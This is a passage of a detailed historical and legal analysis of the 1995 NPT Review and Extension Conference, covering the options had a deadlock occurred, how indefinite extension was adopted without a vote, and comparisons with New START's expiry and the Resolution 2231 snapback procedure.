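The parties might instead have tried to gain time by extending the treaty for a year or two. This would have been harder than suspending the conference, because any extension, however short, needed 90 votes. If 85 states had held out for indefinite extension, and North Korea and the three absent parties had not voted, the remaining 89 states would have been one vote short.

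Graham, who led the US campaign, recalled in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Thomas Graham* (2017) that his plan allowed for being outvoted but not for a compromise. China might have been more flexible. The conference president said in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Jayantha Dhanapala* (2017) that China would have gone along with a renewable 20-year extension if the Non-Aligned Movement had proposed one early enough and the proposal had gained consensus.

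A short extension would also have set an end date with no sure way to extend the treaty again, whereas a recess would at least have left every option open. Bunn saw the same danger in the two-year plan, and Akhtamzyan, in the PIR Center collection, called a fixed-term extension "a death sentence for the treaty".

A third possibility was a joint declaration that the treaty remained in force while the parties kept seeking a decision. If all the parties had accepted it, the declaration would have largely settled the legal question, because it would have been a later agreement about the treaty's meaning. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a conference decision adopted by consensus can count as such an agreement if it expresses a common view on the substance. The absence of some states would not necessarily have prevented this, since silence can count as acceptance when the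 circumstances call for a response.

But one determined objector could have done so. A declaration by 150 states would have carried great political weight without binding the other 28. It would still have constrained the 150, because a government that had affirmed the treaty in May could hardly have claimed in June that the treaty had lapsed.

The United States and the Soviet Union had done something similar in 1977, when their five-year interim agreement on strategic missiles expired before they had negotiated a successor. Each announced that it would keep observing the limits. But those were political statements by two governments that could watch each other's missile silos from space, whereas many of the NPT's 178 parties relied on international inspectors to learn what their neighbours were doing.

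### Who could have ruled on the treaty's status

The NPT contains no clause that sends disputes to a court or an arbitrator. The Vienna Convention has a conciliation procedure for disputes about whether a treaty has ended, but that procedure did not cover the NPT. The convention applies only to treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them, and it did not enter into force for any state until 1980. Its rules on interpretation did apply to the NPT, as customary law.

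A state could have sued another in the International Court of Justice (ICJ) only if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction on some other basis. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only the United Kingdom had a general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in force in 1995. If a non-nuclear state had stopped admitting inspectors because it thought the treaty had lapsed, and a neighbour had sued it, the judgment would have bound only those two states and any other party that intervened in the case. The remaining parties could have ignored it, although most would probably have treated the court's reasoning as authoritative.

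An advisory opinion would have been easier to obtain. The General Assembly or the Security Council can ask the court about any legal question, and the IAEA can ask about legal questions that arise in its own work, which would have included this one. The opinion would not have been binding, but it would have given governments a common text to rely on.

An advisory opinion would also have taken time. In December 1994, the Assembly asked the court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful, and the court answered in July 1996. At that pace, a request in the second half of 1995 would have produced an opinion in 1997. The answer might not have been clear either. In its 1996 opinion, the court said it could not definitively conclude whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons would be lawful for a state acting in self-defence when its survival was at stake.

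The treaty does not empower the Depositaries to interpret it for all parties. All three also wanted indefinite extension. If they had announced that the treaty continued, the states that had just refused to vote for indefinite extension could have dismissed the announcement as an attempt to get what the Depositaries had failed to win at the conference.

UN officials could not have given a legal opinion on whether the treaty still existed. The UN provided the treaty's secretariat but "can't give the legal opinion", du Preez said in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Jean duPreez* (2018), explaining why South Africa's state lawyers had analysed the extension options. Some governments then mistook the analysis for South African policy, and later suspected that American pressure had made South Africa abandon it. Du Preez called this "complete utter nonsense". An opinion on whether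 the treaty still existed would have aroused more suspicion, whichever government had written it.

The Security Council could have acted faster than any court. It cannot give a binding interpretation of a treaty for its parties, but under Chapter VII of the UN Charter it can impose obligations on every UN member, including one that thinks a treaty has lapsed. In Resolution 687 of 1991, it had ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear programme, and Bunn notes that the resolution cited the NPT as part of its justification. A similar order to all non-nuclear states would have made the legal dispute much less urgent. But the Council's five permanent members were the five nuclear-weapon states, and they would have been imposing a duty that the conference had failed to renew. Many non-aligned governments already considered the treaty discriminatory and would have deeply resented this.

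That left the parties themselves, and a deadlock would have shown how far they were from agreeing.

### A treaty in force for some and ended for others

Legally, the NPT could not have lapsed for Iran and continued for Canada. But with no body to decide whether the treaty was still in force, governments could have acted on opposite views for years, and each would have judged the others' conduct by its own view.

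| Conduct after a deadlock | If the treaty continued | If the treaty had lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| A non-nuclear state builds a weapon | Breach of Article II | No breach of the NPT |
| A non-nuclear state refuses IAEA inspectors | Breach of Article III | Lawful unless another agreement requires inspections |
| A supplier sells reactor fuel to a non-nuclear state without safeguards | Breach of Article III | No breach of the NPT |
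| A nuclear-weapon state gives another state a warhead | Breach of Article I | No breach of the NPT |
| A state wants to be free of the treaty | Three months' notice, with reasons | No notice needed |

The notice period for withdrawal would have mattered most to a government considering nuclear weapons. It gave other states three months to respond, and a government that claimed the treaty had lapsed could have denied them that time. Its rivals, even if they believed the treaty was still in force, might then have cited its conduct as the "extraordinary event" that entitled them to withdraw.

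Some states would have kept similar obligations whatever happened to the NPT. For example, the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America is permanent, so it would still have barred its parties from acquiring them. No equivalent treaty was in force for the Middle East, South Asia or Northeast Asia.

The parties have since lived with a smaller dispute of this kind. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and the other parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. They have been able to work around the disagreement at their conferences because it concerned one state and everyone accepted that the treaty itself was in force. After a deadlock in 1995, even attending the next review conference would have implied a position on whether the treaty had lapsed.

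### Safeguards agreements

The IAEA would have immediately faced the question of whether the treaty was still in force, because its inspectors' legal right to enter nuclear plants came from the safeguards agreement that each non-nuclear-weapon party concludes with the agency. Under the IAEA's standard text for these agreements, which dates from the early 1970s, an agreement remains in force as long as the state is party to the NPT. The text has no rule for a dispute about whether the NPT still exists.

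The safeguards agreements would have continued for as long as the treaty did. If it had lapsed, no state would still have been party to it, and the agreements would apparently have ended the same day without any notice. In *A World Without the NPT Redux* (2020), Joseph Pilat, who advised the US delegation in 1995, writes that if the treaty collapsed, the safeguards agreements would "presumably" end along with the obligations in Article III. He is describing a clear failure of the NPT, whereas after a deadlock the IAEA would not have known whether the treaty had failed.

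In June 1995, a government might have refused an inspector entry to a fuel plant on the grounds that its safeguards agreement no longer existed. The IAEA could have insisted that the agreement was still in force, and its Board of Governors could have reported the refusal to the Security Council. The government would have answered that the Board had no authority over it. The Board's members might also have disagreed among themselves, and one of them, India, was outside the NPT and had already spoken of the treaty's expiry.

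The standard IAEA safeguards agreement provides for arbitration, which the NPT lacks. The IAEA and the state each appoint one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. To decide whether the agreement was in force, the tribunal would have had to decide whether the NPT was. Its ruling would have bound only the IAEA and that state, so tribunals in different cases could have reached opposite conclusions about the treaty.

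Older safeguards agreements offered a partial fallback. They covered particular facilities and materials, often imported ones, and the standard NPT safeguards agreement suspended them only while it was in force, so a lapse could have revived them. Pilat accepts that such arrangements might cover some imports and the material produced from them, but points out that large amounts of nuclear material have no fallback. He also doubts that other states would trust these arrangements. He thinks only agreements that were never based on the NPT are certain to continue. Inspections at certain plants in India, Israel and Pakistan would therefore have had a firmer legal basis than inspections in Germany or Japan.

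North Korea would have been an early test of a deadlock's effects. According to ACRONYM, it had suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and claimed a "special status". It was already disputing inspections with the IAEA. In its 1994 agreement with the United States, it promised to remain a party to the NPT and to allow its safeguards agreement to operate. A deadlock would have let it argue that there was no longer a treaty to remain in. Iraq could not have used that argument to end its inspections, because they were based on Resolution 687.

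Doubt about safeguards would also have affected nuclear trade. In the Wilson Center interview, Graham said that while campaigning for votes he had told governments that reactors run for 40 or 60 years under NPT safeguards, so recurring uncertainty about the treaty would be bad for their nuclear programmes. He made the same point in Kenya, where he visited a hospital that used nuclear equipment from the IAEA. He was arguing against limited extensions, but his reasoning applies more strongly to a treaty whose present status was in doubt. A supplier could have demanded separate safeguards from each customer, but Pilat thinks such bilateral arrangements could never replace the IAEA's, particularly for finding undeclared plants.

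### What people expected at the time

Forecasts of what would follow a failure were mostly grim, and most came from people who wanted a long extension. Participants in the 1993 workshop that Chrzanowski summarised thought that if the conference decided on no extension or a very short one, agreements outside the nuclear field, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states had just begun to sign, "could start to unravel".

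Bunn expected some states to plan for nuclear weapons during a short extension, and thought this could become a common strategy among those with the necessary expertise and infrastructure. These included states such as Sweden, Switzerland and South Korea, which he said the NPT had helped turn away from earlier weapons programmes, and others such as Germany, Italy and Japan, which were capable of building weapons but had refrained. He was especially worried about Northeast Asia, where he thought South Korea and Japan might eventually pursue weapons if North Korea kept refusing full inspections.

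In the 1980s Pilat wrote an essay about the effects of a limited extension or none, which he describes as a cautionary tale rather than a prediction. In his 2020 version, he expects a slow decline. Governments would at first defend non-proliferation more loudly than before, and the IAEA would survive, but confidence in safeguards would fall and other interests would gradually take priority.

There were reasons to expect less damage. Bunn himself pointed out that the main nuclear exporters could announce they would keep their export restrictions even if the NPT ended, giving developing countries less reason to end it. In 1989, Graham found it hard to imagine that the parties would choose to end a treaty on which so much nuclear commerce depended. ACRONYM adds that only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities and programmes, so the issue was of little direct concern to many of the others.

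Chrzanowski and Bunn mainly considered a short extension or none, and Pilat considered a collapse. None of these forecasts covered a treaty whose legal force was in dispute. A deadlock that left the treaty in that position would probably have done less harm at first than a clear lapse, because most governments could have gone on as before while waiting for the conference to resume. But it would have given them the same reason to prepare for the worst, and the preparations would have been hard to detect where the treaty allowed them.

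### Plans for failure

Western governments took seriously the risk of losing the vote. Onderco and Nuti call the danger that the treaty would not be extended indefinitely "substantial" after the poorly attended session of September 1994, when diplomats were reporting home that they did not have enough votes. Graham remembers only 50 or 60 supporters in the spring of 1994. He told other governments that the United States needed to win by only one vote and thought it could, though he admits that at first he was "making it up". By January 1995, he says, he no longer feared a vote.

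Western delegations mostly planned how to win. Onderco and Nuti describe a "total focus on lobbying tactics". The delegations gave much thought to the voting mechanism and to preventing a common non-aligned position. The United States was also willing to offer stronger promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and to consider making them legally binding, but it never needed to. That offer might have broken a deadlock by bringing in more votes, but it would not have settled the treaty's status if the votes had still fallen short.

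In the Wilson Center interview, Dhanapala was asked how he would have got the treaty extended if South Africa had not proposed disarmament principles and a stronger review process to accompany the extension. He replied that he "had no plan" except to rely on the majority for indefinite extension that he had counted in private talks with delegations.

The summary of the 2018 discussions mentions no plan for a lapse or a disputed deadlock. This is weak evidence that no government had one, since foreign ministries seldom publish such plans and archives had released only some of the files the historians had requested. Many non-nuclear states had reason to think about the possibility because they "simultaneously wanted and feared" the threat to topple the treaty, as ACRONYM writes.

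## How the treaty was extended without a vote

On 11 May 1995 the delegates extended the treaty without voting, so they never had to face a deadlock. Governments that disliked indefinite extension let it pass as part of a set of decisions that grew out of a South African proposal in the first week of the conference. South Africa had itself come to support indefinite extension less than three weeks earlier.

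### South Africa changes its position

Until the end of March 1995, South African diplomats were working for a rolling extension in which each new period would need a positive vote. Onderco and Van Wyk (2019), in *Birth of a norm champion*, used South African, German and US archives to show that the diplomats kept this position private because they wanted other governments to deduce it, so that South Africa could act as a broker between the Non-Aligned Movement and the West. Their foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, had not formally approved the policy. After consultations in Cairo at the end of March, he said South Africa preferred a limited extension.

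Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them all at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 April. As du Preez recalls, Nzo argued for a limited extension and his adviser Abdul Minty for a single fixed period. (Minty has since said he favoured indefinite extension, and no minutes are available.) Mbeki answered that the treaty was too important to put at risk, and that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was comparable to a basic human right. He wanted South Africa to support indefinite extension and to propose principles on disarmament and non-proliferation alongside it. Goosen and du Preez had one night to draft them. According to a memorandum of the meeting, the principles were "not a condition" of South Africa's support.

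Nzo announced the new position to the conference on 19 April. His eight principles included a nuclear test ban, a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and reductions in existing arsenals. He said they would serve as a "yardstick" for measuring the parties' conduct at each review conference, without amending the treaty. He also argued against a vote, saying that an extension by a simple majority would weaken the treaty. Dhanapala invited the South Africans to his office and asked to use their proposal as the basis for his own negotiations.

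The change also weakened the opposition. When ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, South Africa and Benin led support for indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without a common position.

### The president's consultations

Three committees open to all the parties reviewed how the treaty had worked, while Dhanapala negotiated the extension privately with about 25 delegations, including the five nuclear-weapon states, the coordinators of the political groups, and critics of indefinite extension such as Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia and Mexico. He left out some countries with excellent non-proliferation records, such as Finland and Argentina, to keep the group small enough for practical discussion.

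In his UNIDIR account, Dhanapala writes that he also consulted every delegation that had not declared its position in the general debate. He found a majority for indefinite extension and a strong desire for more nuclear disarmament. By the end of the second week, he was working mainly on what would accompany the extension. Many non-nuclear states feared they would lose their leverage over the nuclear powers once the treaty was permanent. He thought a stronger review process could restore some of that leverage.

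South Africa drafted the principles, and Germany outlined a new review process. On 5 May, Indonesia's rival proposal for 25-year extension periods reached the conference. That same day, Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, met Dhanapala and suggested linking the documents more explicitly. Three days later Indonesia proposed specific disarmament objectives. These went into the South African text, which became the "Principles and Objectives".

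Dhanapala wrote the extension decision himself. In his draft of 7 May, the conference would have decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some governments were willing to accept that such a majority existed but did not want to join a consensus for the extension itself, so he removed the words "by consensus".

### Three decisions and a resolution

The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference* (1995) lists the results in the order below. The last column gives Dhanapala's view of their status.

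| Text | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1, on the review process | Review conferences every five years, with preparatory meetings in the three years before each that also deal with substance | Politically binding |
| Decision 2, on principles and objectives | A test ban treaty by 1996, immediate talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals | Politically binding |
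| Decision 3, on extension | The treaty continues in force indefinitely | Legally binding |
| Resolution on the Middle East | All states in the region should join the treaty and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction | Part of the political foundation, added at the last minute |

The three decisions were ready on Wednesday 10 May, the day voting was due to begin, but the Arab states had not yet agreed to let them pass. Israel had not joined the treaty and had nuclear facilities that inspectors could not visit. Graham later wrote that Egypt had warned Washington in 1994 that it would support any lengthy extension only if Israel first took a concrete step towards joining. Fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution on 9 May that called on Israel by name to join without delay.

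The United States would not accept a text that singled Israel out, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000). When the talks stalled, the Arab states asked Dhanapala to take over, and he obtained another 24 hours from the conference. He settled on a milder text with more powerful sponsors. It called on every state in the region that had not joined the treaty to do so, "without exception", but did not mention Israel. The Arab states would not sponsor this version, so Dhanapala asked Graham whether the three Depositaries would, and they did. The final text, the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995), also presents nuclear-weapon-free zones as a way of strengthening non-proliferation under Article VII.

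Dhanapala does not believe the conference would have extended the treaty without a vote if this dispute had remained open. The Arab states could not have stopped 90 others from voting for indefinite extension, but a single objection would have required a ballot.

### The meeting of 11 May

The decisive meeting was due to start at ten in the morning on Thursday 11 May, but it began at ten past twelve, after Iran had held out for a change to the resolution's wording on the Middle East peace process. The following sequence comes from the verbatim record of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference.

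1. Dhanapala read out Article X.2 and listed the proposals from Mexico, Canada and Indonesia.
2. He presented his own three draft decisions and said it was clear that a majority existed under Article X.2, so a vote would not be necessary.
3. He said that if he heard no objection, he would take it that the conference could adopt the drafts without a vote. Nobody objected, and the conference adopted all three together.
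4. He stated his understanding that the sponsors of the earlier proposals would not pursue them.
5. The conference waived its 24-hour waiting rule for the Middle East resolution and adopted it, with one paragraph amended, also without a vote.

The operative paragraph of the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) first states as fact that "a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension". It then states the legal consequence, that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely".

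A government could accept that a majority favored indefinite extension without favoring it itself. Nigeria, for instance, thought indefinite extension a mistake but could hardly deny that most parties supported it, since Canada's draft had 111 sponsors. A delegate who objected would have had to dispute the majority or insist on counting it, and either would have led to a vote the delegate expected to lose. But by staying silent, these governments also allowed the extension itself, which binds them as fully as it binds the sponsors.

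### Did a majority of the Parties take the decision?

Article X.2 requires a majority of the Parties to take the decision but does not require a ballot. The majority needed was 90, and there are two ways to count the states behind the decision of 11 May. The first is to count every state that took part and did not object, which gives 174, since North Korea stood aside and three parties were absent. The second is to count only those that actively wanted indefinite extension, for which the best evidence is the list of 111 sponsors.

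Counting 174 parties means treating silence as participation in the decision, which is reasonable here because the president had told the delegates what their silence would mean and any of them could have spoken. The count of 111 is open to du Preez's objection that some sponsors had signed without instructions and might have voted differently. But no sponsor challenged the statement that "a majority exists", which would have been false if 22 of them had changed their minds. The two counts support each other, since the sponsors show that the majority was real and the lack of objections shows that the parties accepted the president's finding.

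After the adoption, Malaysia said that indefinite extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference". The rules required a written ballot if the delegates could not reach consensus, so one could argue that the president skipped a compulsory step. But Malaysia had not objected when he asked, and it did not ask him to reopen the decision. The ballot requirement also came from the conference's own rules, not the treaty, and the delegates could do without a ballot if nobody insisted on one.

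The critics also treated the result as valid. Egypt referred to the "majority support" shown at the conference, and Nigeria said it could not stand in the way of the majority. Egypt, Nigeria and Malaysia all reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty. When North Korea left in 2003, it announced a withdrawal and did not claim that the treaty had lapsed in 1995. The decision therefore met the requirement of Article X.2, although it is impossible to know how many states would have voted for it.

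### What the dissatisfied delegations said

Twelve delegations spoke after the adoption, and about half of them had serious reservations. Syria said it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined the treaty. Egypt said it could not support indefinite extension in those circumstances and had favoured a definite one. Jordan still thought Indonesia's proposal was the best solution but had deferred to the majority. Malaysia complained that the nuclear powers had been given a "carte blanche", and Nigeria believed that several other states would have agreed with it "in a free and fair vote".

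China, by contrast, called the decision unanimous, and Canada's delegate, Christopher Westdal, said that the parties had acted "without a vote, as one". Welsh, introducing her interviews with delegates, wrote that 175 countries had agreed "by consensus", a number that includes North Korea. Even Dhanapala uses the word in his book, although he had removed it from the decision. The disagreement is partly about what "consensus" means. Nobody formally objected, which diplomats often call consensus, but Malaysia used the word to mean that the parties agreed on the merits of indefinite extension, which they did not.

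Some of the resentment was about the procedure. ACRONYM reports that a group of non-aligned states "felt cheated" by the adoption without a vote, and describes "victory arrogance" among the nuclear powers once they had what they wanted.

On the day of the decision, Algeria's delegate said that Algeria had joined the NPT a few months earlier, when the treaty's validity "was nearing expiration". The delegate was describing the 25 years as a term that was about to run out, but did so in passing, in a speech welcoming the extension, and gave no legal argument. Still, the remark shows that at least one government with a seat in the president's consultations did not take the treaty's continuation for granted.

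### American pressure and South African diplomacy

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, attribute the outcome mainly to American power. With the Soviet Union gone, they argue, non-aligned states could no longer play one superpower off against the other. President Clinton sent what the *New York Times* called "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico, and the US Secretary of State pointedly noted that an American aid package had just saved Mexico's economy. Senior officials responsible for each region came to New York to lobby its delegations. The US Department of Energy paid to fly in a representative of Palau. The United States had also proposed holding the conference in New York, which suggests that American influence may have contributed to the high attendance.

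Craig and colleagues regard the two political decisions and the resolution as a "face-saving exercise" for governments that had lost. Many on the losing side agreed. Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico said that the parties had wasted a unique opportunity, and compared the new diplomacy to playing in Yankee Stadium. Venezuela's ambassador, Taylhardat, resigned in the final week when his government dropped its opposition, and blamed outside pressure for the change. Westdal, whose government collected the sponsors, conceded that powerful countries had applied pressure but called it "simply wrong" to explain the whole outcome that way.

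The treaty's uncertain fate after a deadlock may also help explain why reluctant states accepted the package. Craig and colleagues argue that holding out was pointless because the United States would have insisted that the treaty continued anyway, as Graham had written in 1989. That would have discouraged only governments that expected his view to prevail, and Craig and colleagues offer no evidence that delegates in New York did. They also accept that a deadlock could have called the treaty's continued application into question. But governments that feared a lapse also had reason to give way, so reluctant states had grounds to accept the package on either reading of Article X.2.

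Some of the dates help to separate the American contribution from the South African one. According to Onderco and Van Wyk, German diplomats estimated in early April that 101 countries were firmly committed to indefinite extension and another 12 were leaning towards it. They still listed South Africa as an opponent. If that estimate was right, a majority existed before Nzo announced his principles, so South Africa did not create it. But the majority was less secure than these numbers make it look, because they counted pledges, and Canada seems to have taken until the third week of the conference to collect 90 signatures.

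Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that indefinite extension would probably have happened even if South Africa had opposed it, but only after a bitter fight over voting that would have left the parties divided. Dhanapala agrees that opposition would not have deterred supporters of indefinite extension from going to a vote. The campaign led by the United States and its allies best explains the majority for indefinite extension, while South Africa's proposal and Dhanapala's negotiations best explain why the minority let it pass.

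The two explanations overlap if American pressure also changed South Africa's mind. Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell wrote to President Nelson Mandela in February 1995. Soon afterwards, Clinton told Mbeki in Washington that permanent renewal was his top foreign policy priority and that he needed Mbeki's help. Vice President Gore discussed it with Mbeki at length over dinner. Du Preez, who handled the letters in Pretoria, denies that they influenced the decision and says he has found no evidence that US pressure did. However, he did not attend Mbeki's Washington meetings, and Onderco and Van Wyk found no South African record of Mbeki's reaction to them. They think Mbeki probably weighed relations with Washington as well as human rights. They are more confident that South Africa itself came up with the idea of the principles, and without that idea Dhanapala would have had much less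 to offer the reluctant states.

### Was the extension conditional?

Iran's delegate gave the most ambitious interpretation of the package on 11 May, saying that the other two decisions were "part and parcel" of the extension and had made possible a "conditional indefinite extension". The nuclear powers and their allies considered each decision independent of the others, according to the Acronym Institute.

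Dhanapala's position lies between these two. He calls the three decisions and the resolution "a single, integrated package", while accepting that they were technically separate. Only the extension was legally binding, but he did not mean that governments were free to ignore the rest. In his view, the package gave the treaty a political foundation that the parties needed before they could agree to extend it without a vote.

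The text gives some support to Iran's position. The preamble to the extension decision emphasises the decisions on the review process and on principles, and Dhanapala included this link to preserve the context for later readers. According to the Acronym Institute, many have also argued that the extension was conditional because the conference adopted the other two decisions first. But the verbatim record shows that Dhanapala asked for objections only once, and the conference adopted all three decisions together.

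The operative paragraph is strong evidence that the extension was unconditional. It bases the extension only on the fact that a majority existed, and it contains no promise that the nuclear powers must keep, no deadline and no procedure for judging whether they have failed. South Africa, which had proposed the principles, asked all states to carry out the decisions without any "qualification or conditionality". Nzo had earlier rejected conditions on the treaty's existence as a form of termination. If the treaty had depended on the nuclear powers' conduct, every party could have decided for itself when the treaty had ended, which would have brought back the uncertainty that the conference had just removed.

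The other decisions may still have legal weight. The parties adopted them without objection as a statement of what the treaty's goals required, so a state could cite them as evidence of what the Article VI duty to negotiate in good faith means in practice. Such an argument could show that a nuclear power had broken the treaty, but it would not end the treaty.

Governments have fulfilled only part of what they promised. They finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. They have not concluded a treaty against producing nuclear material for weapons, and there is no zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2010, the parties agreed that the Middle East resolution of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference would remain valid until its goals were achieved, but they did not make the treaty's survival depend on achieving them.

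Graham, who had worked harder than almost anyone for an unconditional extension, later warned that failure to honour the principles would "endanger the permanent status of the NPT". This is hard to defend as a statement of law, but as a political warning it is close to Dhanapala's, that disappointed states could use their right to withdraw under Article X.1 even if they did not want nuclear weapons.

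### Review conferences that fail

A failed review does not end the treaty, as the parties saw early on. On 12 May 1995, one day after the extension, the same conference closed without a final declaration on how the treaty had worked, mainly because the nuclear powers and the non-aligned states could not agree about disarmament. The treaty remained in force because its duration was already settled.

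The parties later held successful review conferences in 2000 and 2010, but they also had three failures in a row. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

The third failure came on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a line in the final draft under which Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Anonymous diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded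 that there was no consensus and did not submit the draft for adoption.

States also argued over the 1995 bargain in these talks. An early draft said that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle had been removed by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the text.

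Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and the US delegate asked whether review conferences had lost their relevance. Du Preez had warned before the conference that another failure would further erode the treaty's authority but might not directly affect its existence. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the parties' legal obligations remained.

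Nakamitsu's point follows from the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, which means a failed review conference does not affect how long the treaty lasts. This matters because review conferences work by consensus, so one or two governments can block an agreed outcome. In May 2026, delegates could not agree on an eight-page document, but they agreed to start preparing in 2028 for the next review conference and to hold it in 2031.

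## Agreements that state what happens when no decision is taken

Since May 1995, the parties to the NPT have known that the treaty continues even if they agree on nothing. Some other agreements included a provision from the start for what would happen if no decision was taken, and in three of them that provision has since mattered.

| Agreement | Rule if nobody decides anything | What happened |
|---|---|---|
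| New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms | The treaty ends after its term | It ended in February 2026, and neither party disputed this |
| UN Security Council Resolution 2231, on Iran | Old sanctions return after a valid complaint; without one, the resolution ends after ten years | Governments disagree about which of the two happened in 2025 |
| Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases | The treaty continues, but its first targets end in 2012 | New targets came into force on the last day of the period they covered |

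### New START

New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and capped its missiles, bombers and launchers. Article XIV.2 provides that the treaty "shall remain in force for 10 years" unless a later agreement replaces it first. If either party raises the question of extension, the two must consider it together. They may agree to extend the treaty for "no more than five years".

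This clause gives the treaty a term, which Article X.2 of the NPT does not. Both governments had to agree to extend it, so the treaty would end if either refused or if neither acted. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, and the parties agreed on a five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the first term ran out. The second term ended on 5 February 2026.

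Both governments accepted that New START had ended. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the next day that it had expired and "could not legally be further extended" (DiNanno 2026, circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). The Russian Foreign Ministry called the 2021 extension a "one-time option" and concluded that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* 2026).

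The clause is a little less clear than these statements suggest. It does not say that the parties may extend the treaty only once, and a lawyer could have argued that they could agree on another period of up to five years in 2026, much as Venezuela thought Article X.2 could apply again in 2020. But this ambiguity could not have left the two governments disagreeing about whether the treaty was in force, because on any reading it ended if either one opposed a second extension. They could also have prolonged the treaty by amendment, but both would have had to ratify the change under Article XV.

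New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 also made an older dispute irrelevant to what the treaty required from then on. Russia had suspended the treaty in February 2023, although Article XIV provides only for withdrawal, and the United States considered the suspension legally invalid. Both said they would keep to the main numerical limits anyway.

Russia's conduct is the best evidence that the wording was clear. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides voluntarily keep to the limits for at least a year after the treaty ended. A government that wanted the limits to last had a reason to look for an argument that the treaty continued, but Russia asked for a new promise instead. This evidence is limited because the US government did not want the treaty extended and Russia had already stopped carrying out much of it, so neither was likely to try hard to keep it in force.

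Governments disagreed about whether an informal understanding had replaced New START. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reasons to believe it would (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said of the supposed understanding, "I know of no such agreement" (RFE/RL, *New START*). At the end of September 2026, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

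A stated term can therefore settle whether a treaty is in force, but it ends the treaty on a date that may not fit anyone's plans for a successor. Opponents of a fixed term for the NPT feared this outcome in the 1960s. DiNanno said that the expiry would let the United States expand its forces if the president chose to. Liang also reports a warning from Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiators of New START, that Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States if Washington abandoned the limits.

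### Resolution 2231 and the return of sanctions

In July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it on 20 July in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The resolution lifted the Council's earlier sanctions on Iran once inspectors had confirmed its first steps, and set out a procedure for reimposing them, which diplomats call snapback. The relevant rules, in paragraphs 8 to 12, work as follows.

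1. A state taking part in the JCPOA notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the agreement.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council does not adopt that draft, the old sanctions apply again once the 30 days are over.
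4. If the sanctions have not returned, Resolution 2231 itself ends ten years after the JCPOA's Adoption Day, on 18 October 2025, and the old sanctions end for good.

The third rule reverses the usual effect of the veto. A permanent member of the Council can normally block new sanctions, but Russia and China could not stop the old ones from returning, because France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each veto a resolution to keep them lifted. The rule resembles the negative mechanism that delegates discussed for the NPT, except that a government had to start snapback, while NPT parties would have known the date of each vote years ahead.

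The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts that the United States made the first attempt to invoke the procedure in August 2020, two years after President Donald Trump had left the JCPOA. The United States argued that it was still entitled to do so because the resolution named it as a participant, and leaving the agreement had not changed this. Most Council members disagreed, so the Council did not act on the American notification and the attempt failed.

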